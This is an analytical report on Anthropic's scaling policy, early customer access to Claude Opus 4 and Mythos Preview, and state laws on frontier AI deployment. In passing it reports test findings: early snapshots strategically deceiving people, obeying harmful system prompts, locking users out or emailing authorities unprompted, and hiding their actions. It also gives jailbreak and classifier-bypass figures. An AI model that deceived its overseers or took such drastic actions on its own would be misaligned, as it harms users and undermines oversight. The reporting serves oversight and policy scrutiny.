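In versions 2.1 and 2.2, Anthropic gave the Responsible Scaling Officer the job of interpreting the policy. If the wording was unintentionally ambiguous, the company would follow the judgement of the officer or the chief executive and aim to clarify the point in the next update. The same two people approved deployments, so they could decide both whether to give a customer a model and whether doing so counted as deployment. Their discretion was limited because staff could report suspected breaches anonymously and outside reviewers could question the pair's decisions on procedure each year. A reviewer would still have needed a definition of deployment to check the timing of the notice to the board.

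Version 3.0 kept the officer's power of interpretation but dropped the promise to clarify ambiguous wording. It also changed the description of the major contracts the officer must review, from "(i.e., deployment partnerships)" in version 2.2 to "(e.g., deployment partnerships)". Deployment partnerships are now only one example, so the officer could have to review an early-access agreement as a major contract even if Anthropic doesn't regard it as a deployment. A short trial under a customer's existing contract might not count as a major contract.

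Anthropic's explanations of its wording do not settle whether early access counts as deployment. In the October 2024 changelog, it explained that safeguards should vary with the "deployment context", which suggests that it saw internal use and access for trusted users as forms of deployment. Later entries explain changes to thresholds, security, reviews and reporting dates, but none mentions early access. In version 3.4, Anthropic adds that the policy may meet some legal requirements but that it deals with statutory definitions, such as those in California's SB 53, in separate documents.

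## What safety testing is finished before customers get a new model?

Before launch, Anthropic finishes its tests for weapons-related abilities and decides which safeguards a model needs. It rarely publishes the date when the first outside customer gets access, so it is harder to tell whether it does both by then. Some outsiders were using Claude Opus 4 while Anthropic was still testing it for misaligned behaviour.

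### What counts as finished

Anthropic does not need to know exactly how dangerous a model is before launching it. Most of its threshold tests are "rule-out" tests, which can show that a model is too weak to cross a threshold. A model that performs too well to be ruled out gets the stricter safeguards, as Opus 4 did. Proving that a model has crossed a threshold is harder because it usually takes trials with human participants.

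Anthropic launched Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards before it had determined whether the model needed them. It had ruled out a need for the stricter ASL-4 safeguards. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says Anthropic might return to ASL-2 if it found that the model didn't need ASL-3. After launching Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had decided in principle to use ASL-3 safeguards for its next top model whether or not tests showed a need for them, partly to get practice in running them.

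Fortune (2025) reported on launch day that Anthropic had not said what triggered the move to ASL-3. Anthropic published the test results in its system card the same day. In the main trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average, and people who also had Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%, about two and a half times higher. Anthropic considered anything up to 2.8 times acceptable, and five times or more a significant added risk. Opus 4 was within the acceptable range and every participant made critical errors, but the result was too close to the limit for Anthropic to rule out ASL-3.

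Opus 4 also scored 0.83 on one long virology task, above the 0.80 threshold that Anthropic treats as evidence that a model needs ASL-3. It scored 0.72 on another, in the range that calls for more testing. Biosecurity specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte questioned the models over three days. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but still made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

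Anthropic needed time to run the trials, have outsiders grade them and take its report through internal review. If customers had Opus 4 only for the last few days before launch, most of the weapons testing must have come before their access. This is the best reason to think that Anthropic knew roughly how dangerous the model was when customers got it, but it assumes that their access was that short.

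### Misaligned behaviour and the last snapshots

Tests for misaligned behaviour ran later and changed more from one snapshot to the next. Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early snapshot of Opus 4 for sabotage and deception. Apollo found that the snapshot strategically deceived people more than any other leading model it had studied, and wrote that "we advise against deploying this model either internally or externally".

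Anthropic had seen similar behavior in its own tests. Early snapshots followed system prompts, the instructions a developer gives the model at the start of each conversation, far too readily. One snapshot, whose system prompt told it to act as a shopping assistant for illegal online markets, searched for weapons-grade nuclear material. Anthropic then discovered that it had accidentally left out the only dataset at that stage of training that contained harmful system prompts. After it restored the data and made several other changes, the final model very rarely behaved this way.

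Even on launch day, the only outside result on deception was Apollo's, and it came from an earlier snapshot that Anthropic had since corrected. Anthropic believed from its own tests that the final Opus 4 behaved roughly like its other released models in situations like those Apollo tested, and that may well be right.

Early-access customers build products by writing system prompts, which is the setting where this fault appeared. Cursor or Cognition would have no reason to write harmful prompts, but a customer with an early snapshot would have been relying on its own good intentions, because the model's training was not yet a reliable safeguard. Anthropic has not published which snapshots customers received, so it is unclear whether any of those had the fault.

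The system card does mention outside use once. Anthropic reviewed "actual internal and external pilot usage", among other evidence, for signs of hidden goals and found none. At least some outsiders must therefore have used a snapshot before Anthropic completed this assessment. They may have been business customers, invited individuals or both.

The card also compares the values that Opus 4 and Sonnet 3.7 expressed in conversation, using data from pre-deployment testing of an "intermediate snapshot". It does not identify those testers either, and they could all have been employees. Anthropic's staff did test the model widely. The company told them to spend at least an hour looking for surprising behaviour in near-final versions of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and they filed more than 100 formal reports, none of which raised a major new concern about alignment.

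### When did customers get Claude Opus 4?

Five companies reported results with Opus 4 in the launch post, so all had used it before 22 May 2025. According to Anthropic, Cursor called it the state of the art for coding, and Cognition found that it handled critical actions that earlier models had missed. Replit, whose software lets people build applications by describing them, reported more precise changes across multiple files. The payments company Block said it was the first model to improve code quality during editing and debugging in its coding agent, Goose. Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, had the model work on its own for seven hours to restructure an open-source program.

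None of the companies said in that post when their access began. Rakuten must have had access for at least seven hours. Opus 4's training data included web pages collected up to March 2025, so a version trained on all of that data cannot have existed before March 1, 82 days before launch. Post-training also takes time, so access in March is unlikely.

| Step | Date Anthropic published | What the evidence allows |
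|---|---|---|
| Tests of snapshots for dangerous abilities | None | Throughout training |
| Apollo Research's test of an early snapshot | None | Before Anthropic corrected the model's obedience to harmful system prompts |
| Version 2.2 of the RSP replaces version 2.1 | 14 May 2025 | |
| Final decision on ASL-3 for Opus 4 | None | By 22 May 2025 |
| First use by outside customers | None | Between March and 22 May 2025 |
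| Launch and system card | 22 May 2025 | |

The new policy came eight days before the launch, so the rules that applied depend on how long customers had Opus 4 before then. If they had it for a week or less, all their use before launch fell under version 2.2, but if they had it for longer, their use began under version 2.1. The "days" that Anthropic later reported for Opus 4.6 would suggest version 2.2, but Opus 4 was the first model to need new safeguards, and Anthropic may have wanted customers to try it for longer.

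Either way, the rules for customers' use were practically the same. Anthropic's main change in version 2.2 was to stop requiring ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have, or can request, access to the systems that process a model's weights. The security standard protects the weights from theft and applied to any model Anthropic stored, whether or not a customer was using it. Which version of the standard applied therefore depends on when Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out ASL-3, a date it has not published. If that was before 14 May, Anthropic would have had to meet the older, stricter version or approve temporary measures that gave equal protection.

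### Were the ASL-3 safeguards on for early customers?

Anthropic's two reports on the safeguards don't discuss early-access customers, but the company's wording suggests that ASL-3 began on launch day. It wrote that it was "now activating" the standard as part of the launch, and called Opus 4 its first deployment under ASL-3. Its announcement of the new safeguards said that "until now" it had deployed all its models under ASL-2. Taken literally, this means either that early customers used Opus 4 under ASL-2 or that Anthropic did not count their use as deployment. But Anthropic could easily have written "until now" on launch day without thinking of a few customers who had already had the model for some days.

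The classifiers were probably ready by the time customers got the model. Before deployment, Anthropic tested near-final classifiers with a near-final model, according to its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). The classifiers blocked everything from an internal trial on planning an attack. They also blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 examples of harmful biology questions that Anthropic had disguised using known jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get around a model's safeguards. On a harder set of attacks that had beaten an early version, the new classifiers blocked 98.3%, compared with 93.1% for a previous system.

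These figures come from automated tests, and Anthropic generated some of the answers with an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its largest trial with human attackers used earlier classifiers that guarded against chemical weapons. The classifiers Anthropic put into service were smaller and were designed to block fewer harmless requests, so the company warned they might be easier to bypass.

Before launch, Anthropic also paid outsiders to attack the new classifiers, but on Sonnet 3.7. They could switch to Opus 4 only after launch. This made sense as a test of the classifiers, which work separately from the model. Anthropic also had some outside partners test near-final systems. But coding companies were already using Opus 4 before launch, and more people probably tried it for the quality of its code than tried to break its new protections.

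Anthropic had a practical reason to leave the classifiers on for customers, because testing without them would have given a misleading idea of the finished product. The classifiers make the model more expensive to run and sometimes block harmless requests. The "safety fallbacks" in Cursor's menu entry of July 2026 suggest that at least one later early-access copy had such protections. Neither point proves that early-access customers had the classifiers on Opus 4. The coding companies would hardly have noticed them, since they initially covered only biological weapons.

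### Later models

Some later models needed no new threshold tests. One was Claude Opus 4.1, for which Anthropic published system card material on 5 August 2025, eleven weeks after launching Opus 4. Anthropic found that Opus 4.1 was not "notably more capable" than Opus 4, and ran automated tests voluntarily. Customers could get access to such a model at any point because there was no required test to finish first.

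Opus 4.6 is the clearest case of overlap between testing and outside use. Customers had earlier versions of the model, and the pilot with outside users ran in the same week that Apollo Research received a new snapshot. The system card mentions the customers mainly as a source of observations about the model's behaviour. Anthropic's post about the four companies mentions neither safety tests nor classifiers.

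The early uses of Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 that Anthropic publicised, by Stripe and Zapier, were commercial, and neither example shows which snapshot the customer had.

The same timing problem arose with Claude Opus 4.8, which launched on 28 May 2026, two days after Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in version 3.3 of the policy. A customer who got the model three days before launch would have started under the old threshold. This made little practical difference, because Anthropic judged Opus 4.8 weaker overall than Mythos Preview, which it had given to selected organisations the month before.

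Anthropic now often judges a new model partly by comparing it with a stronger one. In its Transparency Hub, Anthropic writes that it evaluates models for catastrophic risks "before we release them", and that Claude Sonnet 5.5 is no more capable than its most advanced models. If Anthropic has already assessed a stronger model and put suitable safeguards in place, it takes little risk in letting a customer try a weaker one before the paperwork is complete. Finishing the assessment before customers get access matters most when a model is more capable than any Anthropic has already assessed, as Mythos Preview was in April 2026.

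### If Anthropic finds a dangerous ability too late

Suppose Anthropic gives twenty software companies an unreleased model without classifiers on a Monday and plans to launch it the following week. On Thursday, outside experts find that the model can guide a beginner through the hardest stage of growing a dangerous virus, a capability that earlier tests missed.

If customers use the model through Anthropic's servers, the company can cut them off that day, and they keep no copy. It could also leave the model running and block all questions about biology, or send them to a weaker model. If its existing classifiers don't cover the new danger, it can train new ones quickly. In a test of this method against jailbreaks, Anthropic needed 30 to 40 minutes to create a new classifier and another hour or two to evaluate it, though it noted that putting one into service could take days. The new training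 data cut the attackers' success rate from 11% to 0.53%.

With logs, Anthropic could search three days of requests to see whether anyone had asked about the virus. It runs such searches with classifiers that are slower and more accurate than its real-time ones, but only on data that its retention and privacy rules allow it to keep. If a customer has already put the model into a product, Anthropic may see only the customer's account and need the customer's help to find the person who asked.

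No control can retract an answer a model has already given. Anthropic considered the possibility that someone might quickly get a good plan from a model and carry it out over several months without further help. It thought this less likely than an attacker returning repeatedly for advice, but admitted it could not be confident. If the experts had finished before Monday, Anthropic could have delayed the customers' access, and the customers would have lost only a few days of preparation.

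### How much risk can a small group add?

Anthropic's analysis supports the view that a few known companies add little weapons risk in a few days. Anthropic expects that a person without expert knowledge would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to build a weapon, which is longer than customers had early access to Opus 4.6. It also accepts some exposure to the whole public, since it predicted that an effective, publicly known jailbreak for a model under ASL-3 would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. Giving twenty companies access for a week exposes a model to far fewer people than one such day.

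The argument is weaker if the classifiers are off. Anthropic wrote that effective jailbreaks for most AI models without such classifiers are widely known, so a customer's malicious employee would need little skill to get past the model's training. Jailbreaking a model with classifiers on takes substantial work. In the human trial of the earlier version, 339 people got past the classifiers on one question, but only four did so on all eight, and each needed an estimated 33 hours or more. A determined person could fit 33 hours into a week-long early-access period, but would then have little time left to use the result.

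Anthropic also has to know who is in the group and monitor them. It has published checks like this for customers who are exempt from its classifiers. They must have an established relationship with the company, pass a check that the organisation is legitimate, have basic security and have followed the usage policy. Anthropic then monitors their use and watches for stolen API keys, which would let an outsider pose as the customer. Early-access customers like Shopify and Harvey would probably pass these checks easily, but a stolen key would be as useful to a thief during early access as after launch.

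Limiting a model to a small group of customers offers less protection if the model misbehaves on its own, since that can happen with just one customer. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4 sometimes locked people out of systems or emailed the authorities and the press when it had command-line access, evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users and instructions to act boldly. In 414 simulated conversations, Anthropic counted 58 in which the model took surprising, high-impact action without direct prompting, compared with 45 for Sonnet 3.7. Coding companies give models command-line access every day. They know they are testing an unfinished product and can keep it away from their live systems, so most of the harm would fall on companies that had accepted the risk. Their own customers, whose data might be in those systems, would not have agreed to it.

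## Did customers' early use of Claude Mythos Preview breach the scaling policy?

The early use probably did not breach the policy if "public" has its ordinary meaning, but Anthropic's own wording gives real support to the opposite view. Outside customers were using Claude Mythos Preview by 26 March 2026, and Anthropic published its analysis of the model's risks on 7 April. Its policy called for such an analysis whenever it chose to "publicly deploy" a model much more capable than those it had already assessed. On 7 April Anthropic cited this rule for Mythos Preview, even though only approved organisations could use the model. If their access made the deployment public, it is hard to see why the March customers' access did not.

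### What happened between February and June 2026

Anthropic wrote in the system card for Mythos Preview that early signs in training pointed to very strong general abilities. For the first time, it held a 24-hour internal review of a model's alignment before widespread internal use, to make sure the model would not damage the company's systems. Staff got an early version on 24 February, the day version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy took effect.

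According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on the risk of Mythos Preview causing harm by acting on its own, the company next released the model to "a small set of external customers via a limited research access program". The report does not name the customers or say when they got access.

The first public evidence of that access came from a leak. On 26 March, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files where anyone could find them, including a draft announcement of a model called Claude Mythos. Anthropic blamed human error in setting up its publishing software, and blocked searches of the files after Fortune contacted it. A spokesperson confirmed that "a small group of early access customers" was testing the model and described this as standard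 practice in the industry.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since staff got the model |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Staff start using an early version; version 3.0 of the policy takes effect | 0 |
| By 26 March | First outside customers have the model | 30 at most |
| 26 March | Fortune reports the leak; Anthropic confirms early access | 30 |
| 2 April | Version 3.1 of the policy takes effect | 37 |
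| 7 April | Anthropic announces Project Glasswing and publishes the system card and the Alignment Risk Update | 42 |
| 26 May | Version 3.3 of the policy takes effect | 91 |
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 105 |

### How early access became a restricted release

Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for using Mythos Preview to find and fix weaknesses in important software. The announcement named eleven outside "launch partners": Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so they could scan their own code and open-source projects. Anthropic promised to share what it learned with the rest of the industry.

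Anthropic kept the model from the public because of its hacking skills. In tests, Mythos Preview found and exploited, without human help, zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers. This ability can help defenders repair systems or attackers break into them. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic called the model "strikingly capable" at such work. The model also broadly outperformed Claude Opus 4.6, which was then two months old.

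The partners could use the model only for defensive cybersecurity, and Anthropic's ordinary usage policy still applied. Anthropic put newer and more robust classifiers on the model to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and controlled who could get exemptions from them. It judged these protections at least as strong as its earlier ASL-3 safeguards. Its reward scheme for finding ways around the classifiers would still run on generally available models, since few people could use this one.

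Anthropic stated in a footnote that its decision not to make Mythos Preview generally available did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy's capability thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned models, and automated research, but not hacking. The danger that kept the model from the public was therefore outside the policy's main scope, which limits what the policy required of Anthropic before 7 April.

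Anthropic planned a limited release before the announcement. In the leaked draft, it wrote that it was releasing the model "in early access to organizations" to give them a head start against a coming wave of AI-driven attacks. According to Nolan, the draft also described the model as expensive to run and not ready for general release. Anthropic was already using the term "early access" for much the same arrangement it later named Project Glasswing.

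When Anthropic announced the project, it wrote that "many of our partners" had been using the model for several weeks and published statements on what they had found. At least some early-access customers therefore became restricted-release customers without a public launch in between. In March, a customer could reasonably have expected an ordinary launch to follow, as it had after the trials of Opus 4.6. Instead, Anthropic released a different model, Fable 5, to the public nine weeks after the announcement. It launched Mythos 5 at the same time to take over the restricted role.

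Restricting a model to approved organisations also depends on the security of the systems they use to reach it. Unauthorised users reportedly got access to Mythos Preview through a third-party vendor's environment. This is normally less serious than stealing the model's weights, because Anthropic can close the route and the intruders keep no copy of the model. But it weakens the case for restricted release, since vetting an organisation doesn't screen people who get in through a supplier. Even a few users could do a lot of harm quickly with a model that can break into major operating systems.

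### The critic's argument

The charge that Anthropic broke its policy comes from a forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*. The critic set out to examine Anthropic's internal use of the model. Claude Opus 4.6, which the critic was using as an assistant, pointed out that the early release to customers might be a public deployment, and the critic came to consider this the stronger charge.

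The critic relies on section 3.1 of the policy, which requires Anthropic to publish a discussion of any publicly deployed model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than those in its latest Risk Report. The rule is the same in versions 3.0 and 3.1, so it doesn't matter which was in force when a customer got access.

The argument has five steps:

1. Mythos Preview was significantly more capable than Opus 4.6, the strongest model in the latest Risk Report. Anthropic wrote this itself in the system card.
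2. Anthropic cited the rule on public deployment in the same part of the system card, so it seems to have counted the Glasswing release as a public deployment even though the general public had no access.
3. The launch partners had already been using the model for several weeks.
4. No principled definition makes access for 40 further organisations public while leaving out earlier access for the launch partners, whose products are so widely used that a failure could affect "the whole internet".
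5. Anthropic therefore deployed the model publicly some weeks before 7 April and should have published its discussion then.

The critic concluded that Anthropic had "probably" made a mistake and had violated the policy under most plausible readings. The post also describes the dispute as nitpicking that matters little for the largest risks from AI, except as a sign of whether Anthropic can follow its own checklist. The critic argues that if the company gets an easy question like this wrong, it is more likely to get harder ones wrong under the same time pressure.

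### Had Anthropic already determined that the model was more capable?

Nobody disputes that the model was much more capable, but the rule applies only once Anthropic has determined this. Under the formal process described in the system card, Anthropic's experts write up their findings, colleagues comment on them, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination. Anthropic has not published the date of that decision for Mythos Preview. If the officer made it in April, Anthropic could argue that the duty did not yet exist in March, regardless of who was using the model.

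This would be a weak defence. On 26 March an Anthropic spokesperson called the model "a step change" and the most capable the company had built. The leaked draft reported dramatically higher scores than Opus 4.6 on tests of coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity. A company that has reached this view should not be able to postpone a duty by leaving a form unsigned, although a strict reading of the policy would allow it.

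### How long did customers have the model before 7 April?

The evidence of earlier access is strong. Anthropic confirmed it to a journalist at the time and again in the Glasswing announcement and the Alignment Risk Update. "Several weeks" normally means at least three, so many of the partners would have had access by 17 March. Access cannot have begun before 24 February, because Anthropic's staff had the model first. The customers therefore had it for three to six weeks. This appears to be the longest early access that Anthropic has confirmed for any model since the first Claude, and far longer than the "days" it described for Opus 4.6.

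It is less certain who these customers were. The critic takes them to be the launch partners, which fits Anthropic's phrase "a small set of external customers". But Anthropic also wrote "many of our partners", which could include some of the 40 other organisations. The critic notes in a footnote that early access for those organisations would make the breach more straightforward, since Anthropic seems to have treated their access as part of a public deployment.

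### Was the model publicly deployed?

The case depends on the second step. In the system card, Anthropic paraphrased its duty as applying "if we release a model" that is significantly more capable, and immediately said that Mythos Preview was such a model. This most naturally implies that Anthropic believed the duty applied on 7 April. One commenter on the post considered this the best argument for a breach, though not a conclusive one.

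Another commenter, called Rohin in a reply, does not work at Anthropic. He thought "public deployment" more naturally means that a member of the general public can use the model. He suggested that nobody at Anthropic had thought hard about the paragraph, and that it might have come from an earlier system card or from a time when staff still planned to release the model to everyone.

The first explanation is wrong because there was no earlier card to copy from. Mythos Preview's system card was the first that Anthropic published under version 3 of the policy, and the rule it quotes did not exist before 24 February. The second is possible, although the leaked draft shows that by late March Anthropic already intended to begin with selected organisations.

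A footnote in the card supports Rohin's reading better than his own explanations do. In it, Anthropic explains that it renamed this section of its system cards, previously called "Release decision process", partly because "the model has not been released". If a release triggers the duty and there had been none, Anthropic was not required to publish a discussion even on 7 April and did so voluntarily. Yet a few pages earlier, Anthropic wrote that it had decided to "release the model to a small number of partners". Whether the rule applied depends on which of these two meanings of "release" Anthropic chooses.

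Anthropic had another reason to publish the Alignment Risk Update. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, a promise it mentioned on 10 February in its log of policy changes. Mythos Preview met that condition, so Anthropic might have published the update without believing that it had publicly deployed anything. However, Anthropic described the update as part of implementing version 3 of the policy, and the older promise does not explain why the system card quotes the rule on public deployment.

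Several replies objected to the narrow reading on other grounds. One pointed out that under that reading, Mythos Preview falls between internal and public models, where the policy has no reporting rules. This omission is a fault in the policy and a reason to change it, but it is weaker evidence of what "publicly" means, because drafters often fail to foresee a case.

Another commenter was tired of seeing Anthropic imply a commitment and then point out, when challenged, that it had never technically made one. On this view, unclear wording in the policy should count against Anthropic, as courts often read ambiguous contract terms against the side that wrote them. But the policy isn't a contract, and the Responsible Scaling Officer has the power to interpret its wording.

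No reply under the post is marked as coming from Anthropic, and Anthropic does not mention the charge in its log of policy changes.

### Is there a line between the early customers and the Glasswing partners?

If the Glasswing release was public, the critic is right that the earlier access is hard to exclude. Anthropic could still try to distinguish the two in one of a few ways.

Anthropic could argue that a deployment becomes public when the company announces it. This fits the dates, because Anthropic published everything on the day of the announcement. But a company could then put off its duty to publish for as long as it kept the deployment quiet. In any case, the leak had made the model's existence and its early customers known on 26 March.

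Anthropic could also argue that the first customers were only testing the model, as the name "limited research access program" suggests, and that real use began with Glasswing. The partners' statements are evidence against this. If the partners had several weeks of findings to report on launch day, they were probably already doing the work the project was set up for.

Nothing in the policy suggests that the number of customers determines whether access is private or public, although a numerical limit would be easier to apply. Such a limit could, for example, treat access for eleven companies as private and access for more than fifty as public. But the eleven include the makers of the most widely used operating systems and cloud services. The critic describes these companies as close to the worst possible choice if the concern is what a misaligned model could do inside a customer's systems.

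The critic prefers a rule that counts any use outside Anthropic as public deployment. The rule would be clear, but, like the strict reading of the earlier versions, it would need an exception for outside safety testers, whose results Anthropic used in its risk assessment of Mythos Preview. The exception would work only if Anthropic could not also describe ordinary customers as testers.

### How late would the discussion have been?

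The policy sets no publication deadline for public deployments. It says only "when we publicly deploy", which the critic reads as requiring immediate publication. The next sentence of the policy allows 30 days for internal models.

Immediate publication is still the better reading. The sentence is in a paragraph on timing, and it suggests putting the discussion in the system card, which Anthropic normally publishes on launch day. It would also be odd to set a deadline for a model that only employees use but none for a model that outsiders use. But if the 30-day deadline also applied to outside use, Anthropic could have met it. Customers who got the model on 17 March had been using it for 21 days on 7 April. The discussion would have been late only if access began before 8 March.

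The early use breached the policy only if "publicly" is read broadly and "when" is read strictly. Anthropic's citation of the rule makes the broad reading of "publicly" more plausible than the policy alone does, but the footnote in the same document supports the narrow reading. A fair reviewer could decide either way, though the narrow reading seems somewhat more likely to be what Anthropic meant.

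The update Anthropic published on 7 April also did little to address the critic's worry about the partners. Anthropic judged the risk from misaligned actions to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". It found that the model sometimes used worrying methods to get around obstacles, and that earlier versions had in rare cases tried to hide what they were doing. But because the model was not generally available, Anthropic left out every way in which use by outsiders could lead to harm, so the analysis covers what Mythos Preview might do inside Anthropic but not inside Cisco or JPMorganChase.

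Earlier publication would still have been useful. Anthropic wrote in the system card that, late in its evaluation, it had discovered oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model's abilities and of relying too much on the model's written reasoning as a sign of what it was doing. Customers may already have had the model by then, depending on when "late" was. Anthropic may have warned them privately, but it has not described doing so.

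### The separate rule for internal use

Anthropic also had a duty that did not depend on customers. It had to publish a discussion within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose "significant risks" beyond those of its public models. If it determined this about Mythos Preview on 24 February, the first day of internal use, the discussion was due on 25 or 26 March, depending on whether 24 February counts as the first of the 30 days. Anthropic published it about twelve days after that. The critic was unsure whether this was a breach.

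A breach required the model's risks to be significant. Anthropic concluded that the overall risk was "very low, but higher", which may or may not qualify, depending on what "significant" describes. Claude Opus 4.6, whose answer the critic reproduced at length, argued that the word describes the difference between the new model and the old ones, and that this difference was plainly significant. The critic thought the increase might also have to be large in absolute terms. Anthropic's own usage supports the critic, since it opened the update by asking whether the model posed a "significant risk" and answered that the risk was very low. Claude's opinion is weak evidence because it came from an Anthropic model answering a user who already suspected a breach, but its point about grammar is reasonable.

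Models used for "large-scale, fully autonomous research" always counted, however low their risk. Anthropic wrote that staff used Mythos Preview widely in research and model training, sometimes with little human involvement, and extensively as an autonomous agent. That use comes close to the description. The critic guessed that Anthropic would not consider it large-scale, fully autonomous research, and Anthropic did not address the question in either document's summary of the model's use and risks.

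The more serious problem is that the 30 days begin when Anthropic makes its determination, and the policy sets no deadline for making it. Claude quoted Anthropic as admitting that it did not know the level of risk when it first chose to use the model internally. If so, the determination came later, and the 30 days may not have run out by 7 April. The admission also suggests that Anthropic let its staff use the model widely without knowing how risky this was. The 24-hour review shows that it had at least suspected a problem. The critic would require Anthropic to make the determination before internal use begins, since the danger of sabotage comes mainly from use inside the company.

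The strongest model in Anthropic's first Risk Report, published in February with the new policy, was Opus 4.6. If staff already had Mythos Preview by then, and Anthropic had already judged it riskier than its public models, the report should have covered it. The timing looks suspicious, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic deliberately left the model out, because the company could have avoided the question by giving staff access a day later.

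Version 3.1 of the policy would not have changed the outcome, although under it Anthropic compared internal models with those in an earlier Risk Report. The critic suggested that this change might have excluded Mythos Preview because no earlier report existed, but there was one from February, and Mythos Preview would still have been compared with Opus 4.6.

This second duty also could not have applied to the model's hacking skills, because it covered only risks linked to the capability thresholds. Until Anthropic publicly deployed Mythos Preview, the policy did not require the company to tell anyone about those skills, which worried it more than any of the model's other abilities.

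### What changed in May 2026, and what Anthropic would owe today

Version 3.3 took effect on 26 May, seven weeks after the Glasswing announcement. Anthropic recorded that it "refines our approach to off-cycle updates regarding the risks of individual models". Off-cycle updates are the discussions at issue here, which Anthropic publishes between Risk Reports. The present wording is in version 3.4, but it probably dates from version 3.3, because Anthropic listed no further change to these updates for version 3.4.

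Under the present rule, Anthropic must publish an analysis when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than all the models whose risks it has already analysed in public. The earlier analyses can be in a Risk Report, a system card or another public document, whereas under version 3.0 only the latest Risk Report counted.

Some of the faults that the critic listed are gone and others remain:

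| Problem the critic raised | Version 3.0 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as public deployment | No definition | No definition |
| When Anthropic must decide whether an internal model is riskier | No deadline | No deadline |
| Which risks count for an internal model | Unclear footnote about risks "arising from the capability thresholds" | Misalignment and automated research |
| How much riskier an internal model must be | "Significant risks above and beyond" those of public models | Risks that "significantly exceed" those of models already analysed |

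The last change largely settles the argument over grammar in Claude's favour, because "significantly" now describes the difference between models. Anthropic would still have to decide whether a slight increase in a very low risk is significant. The critic had suggested that Anthropic state its answer in each risk update, which would have taken one sentence in the update on Mythos Preview.

Anthropic has not linked the change to the dispute, and it mentioned neither Mythos Preview nor any criticism in its note on version 3.3. Nearly two months earlier, in its note on version 3.1, it credited readers with spotting two unclear passages, one on the pace of AI research and one on its freedom to pause development. Anthropic sometimes acknowledges such comments, so its silence in May could mean that it had another reason for the change.

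One practical reason for the change is that the old rule required Anthropic to compare each new public model with the latest Risk Report, even if it had since published a full analysis of a stronger model. If the February report was still the latest, the old rule could have required a new discussion of Claude Opus 4.8, which was weaker than Mythos Preview and came out two days after version 3.3. Under the new rule, the published analysis of Mythos Preview made that discussion unnecessary.

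The change would have helped Anthropic little in March 2026, when it had not yet published an analysis of any model as capable as Mythos Preview. Anthropic would have had to provide one if the customers' access was a public deployment, or if it judged the risk of misalignment or automated research significantly greater than before. The Responsible Scaling Officer would have had to make both judgements, still without a definition of public deployment or a deadline for assessing the internal risk.

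## Do laws on frontier AI count early access as deployment?

Under California and New York law, a developer deploys a frontier AI model when it lets an outside company use the model, even if the public can't, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A customer's private trial probably fits that exception, but a paid restricted release probably doesn't. Duties under the EU's AI Act begin when a model first becomes available on the European market, and it is less clear whether a private trial counts.

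### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, a few weeks before customers tried Claude Opus 4.6. According to the legislation tracker GovBuddy's copy of the law, *SB 53* (2025), it covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. It places the most extensive duties on "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Anthropic endorsed the law and published a framework for complying with it, so it evidently expects the law to apply to its most capable models.

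Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model by making it "available to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", even if only one company gets access. Access "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model" doesn't count as deployment.

The developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The report gives the model's release date, languages, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card can contain all of this. The same duty applies to a "substantially modified" version of an existing model. If an early customer's snapshot counted as deployed, Anthropic might have to publish one report before the trial and another at launch.

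Several duties don't depend on deployment. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of that risk from its internal use of models. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. Anthropic would have to report such deception even if it happened during a customer's private trial.

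### When is access mainly for evaluation?

The exception covers any kind of evaluation, not just evaluation by safety testers. When Harvey scored Opus 4.6 on its legal benchmark, it was evaluating the model in the ordinary sense of the word.

Preparing for launch day is harder to classify. The exception covers developing the frontier model, but a coding company that adjusts its software to a new Claude model is developing its own product. Anthropic gets both feedback and customers who are ready to sell on launch day, so a court would have to decide which purpose was primary. The wording ties the purpose to making the model available, which suggests that Anthropic's reasons matter more than the customer's. But if Anthropic knows what customers do with the model, that use is good evidence of its reasons.

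Stripe's early use of Claude Fable 5 on a 50-million-line codebase shows how a dispute could arise. If Stripe ran the update to see whether the model could manage it, that was evaluation, but if it then put the new code into service, it also got real work out of an unreleased model. Mozilla's search for security flaws with Mythos 5.2 is similar, because finding real flaws both tests the model and helps protect the browser, and this kind of work looks less like a trial the longer it continues.

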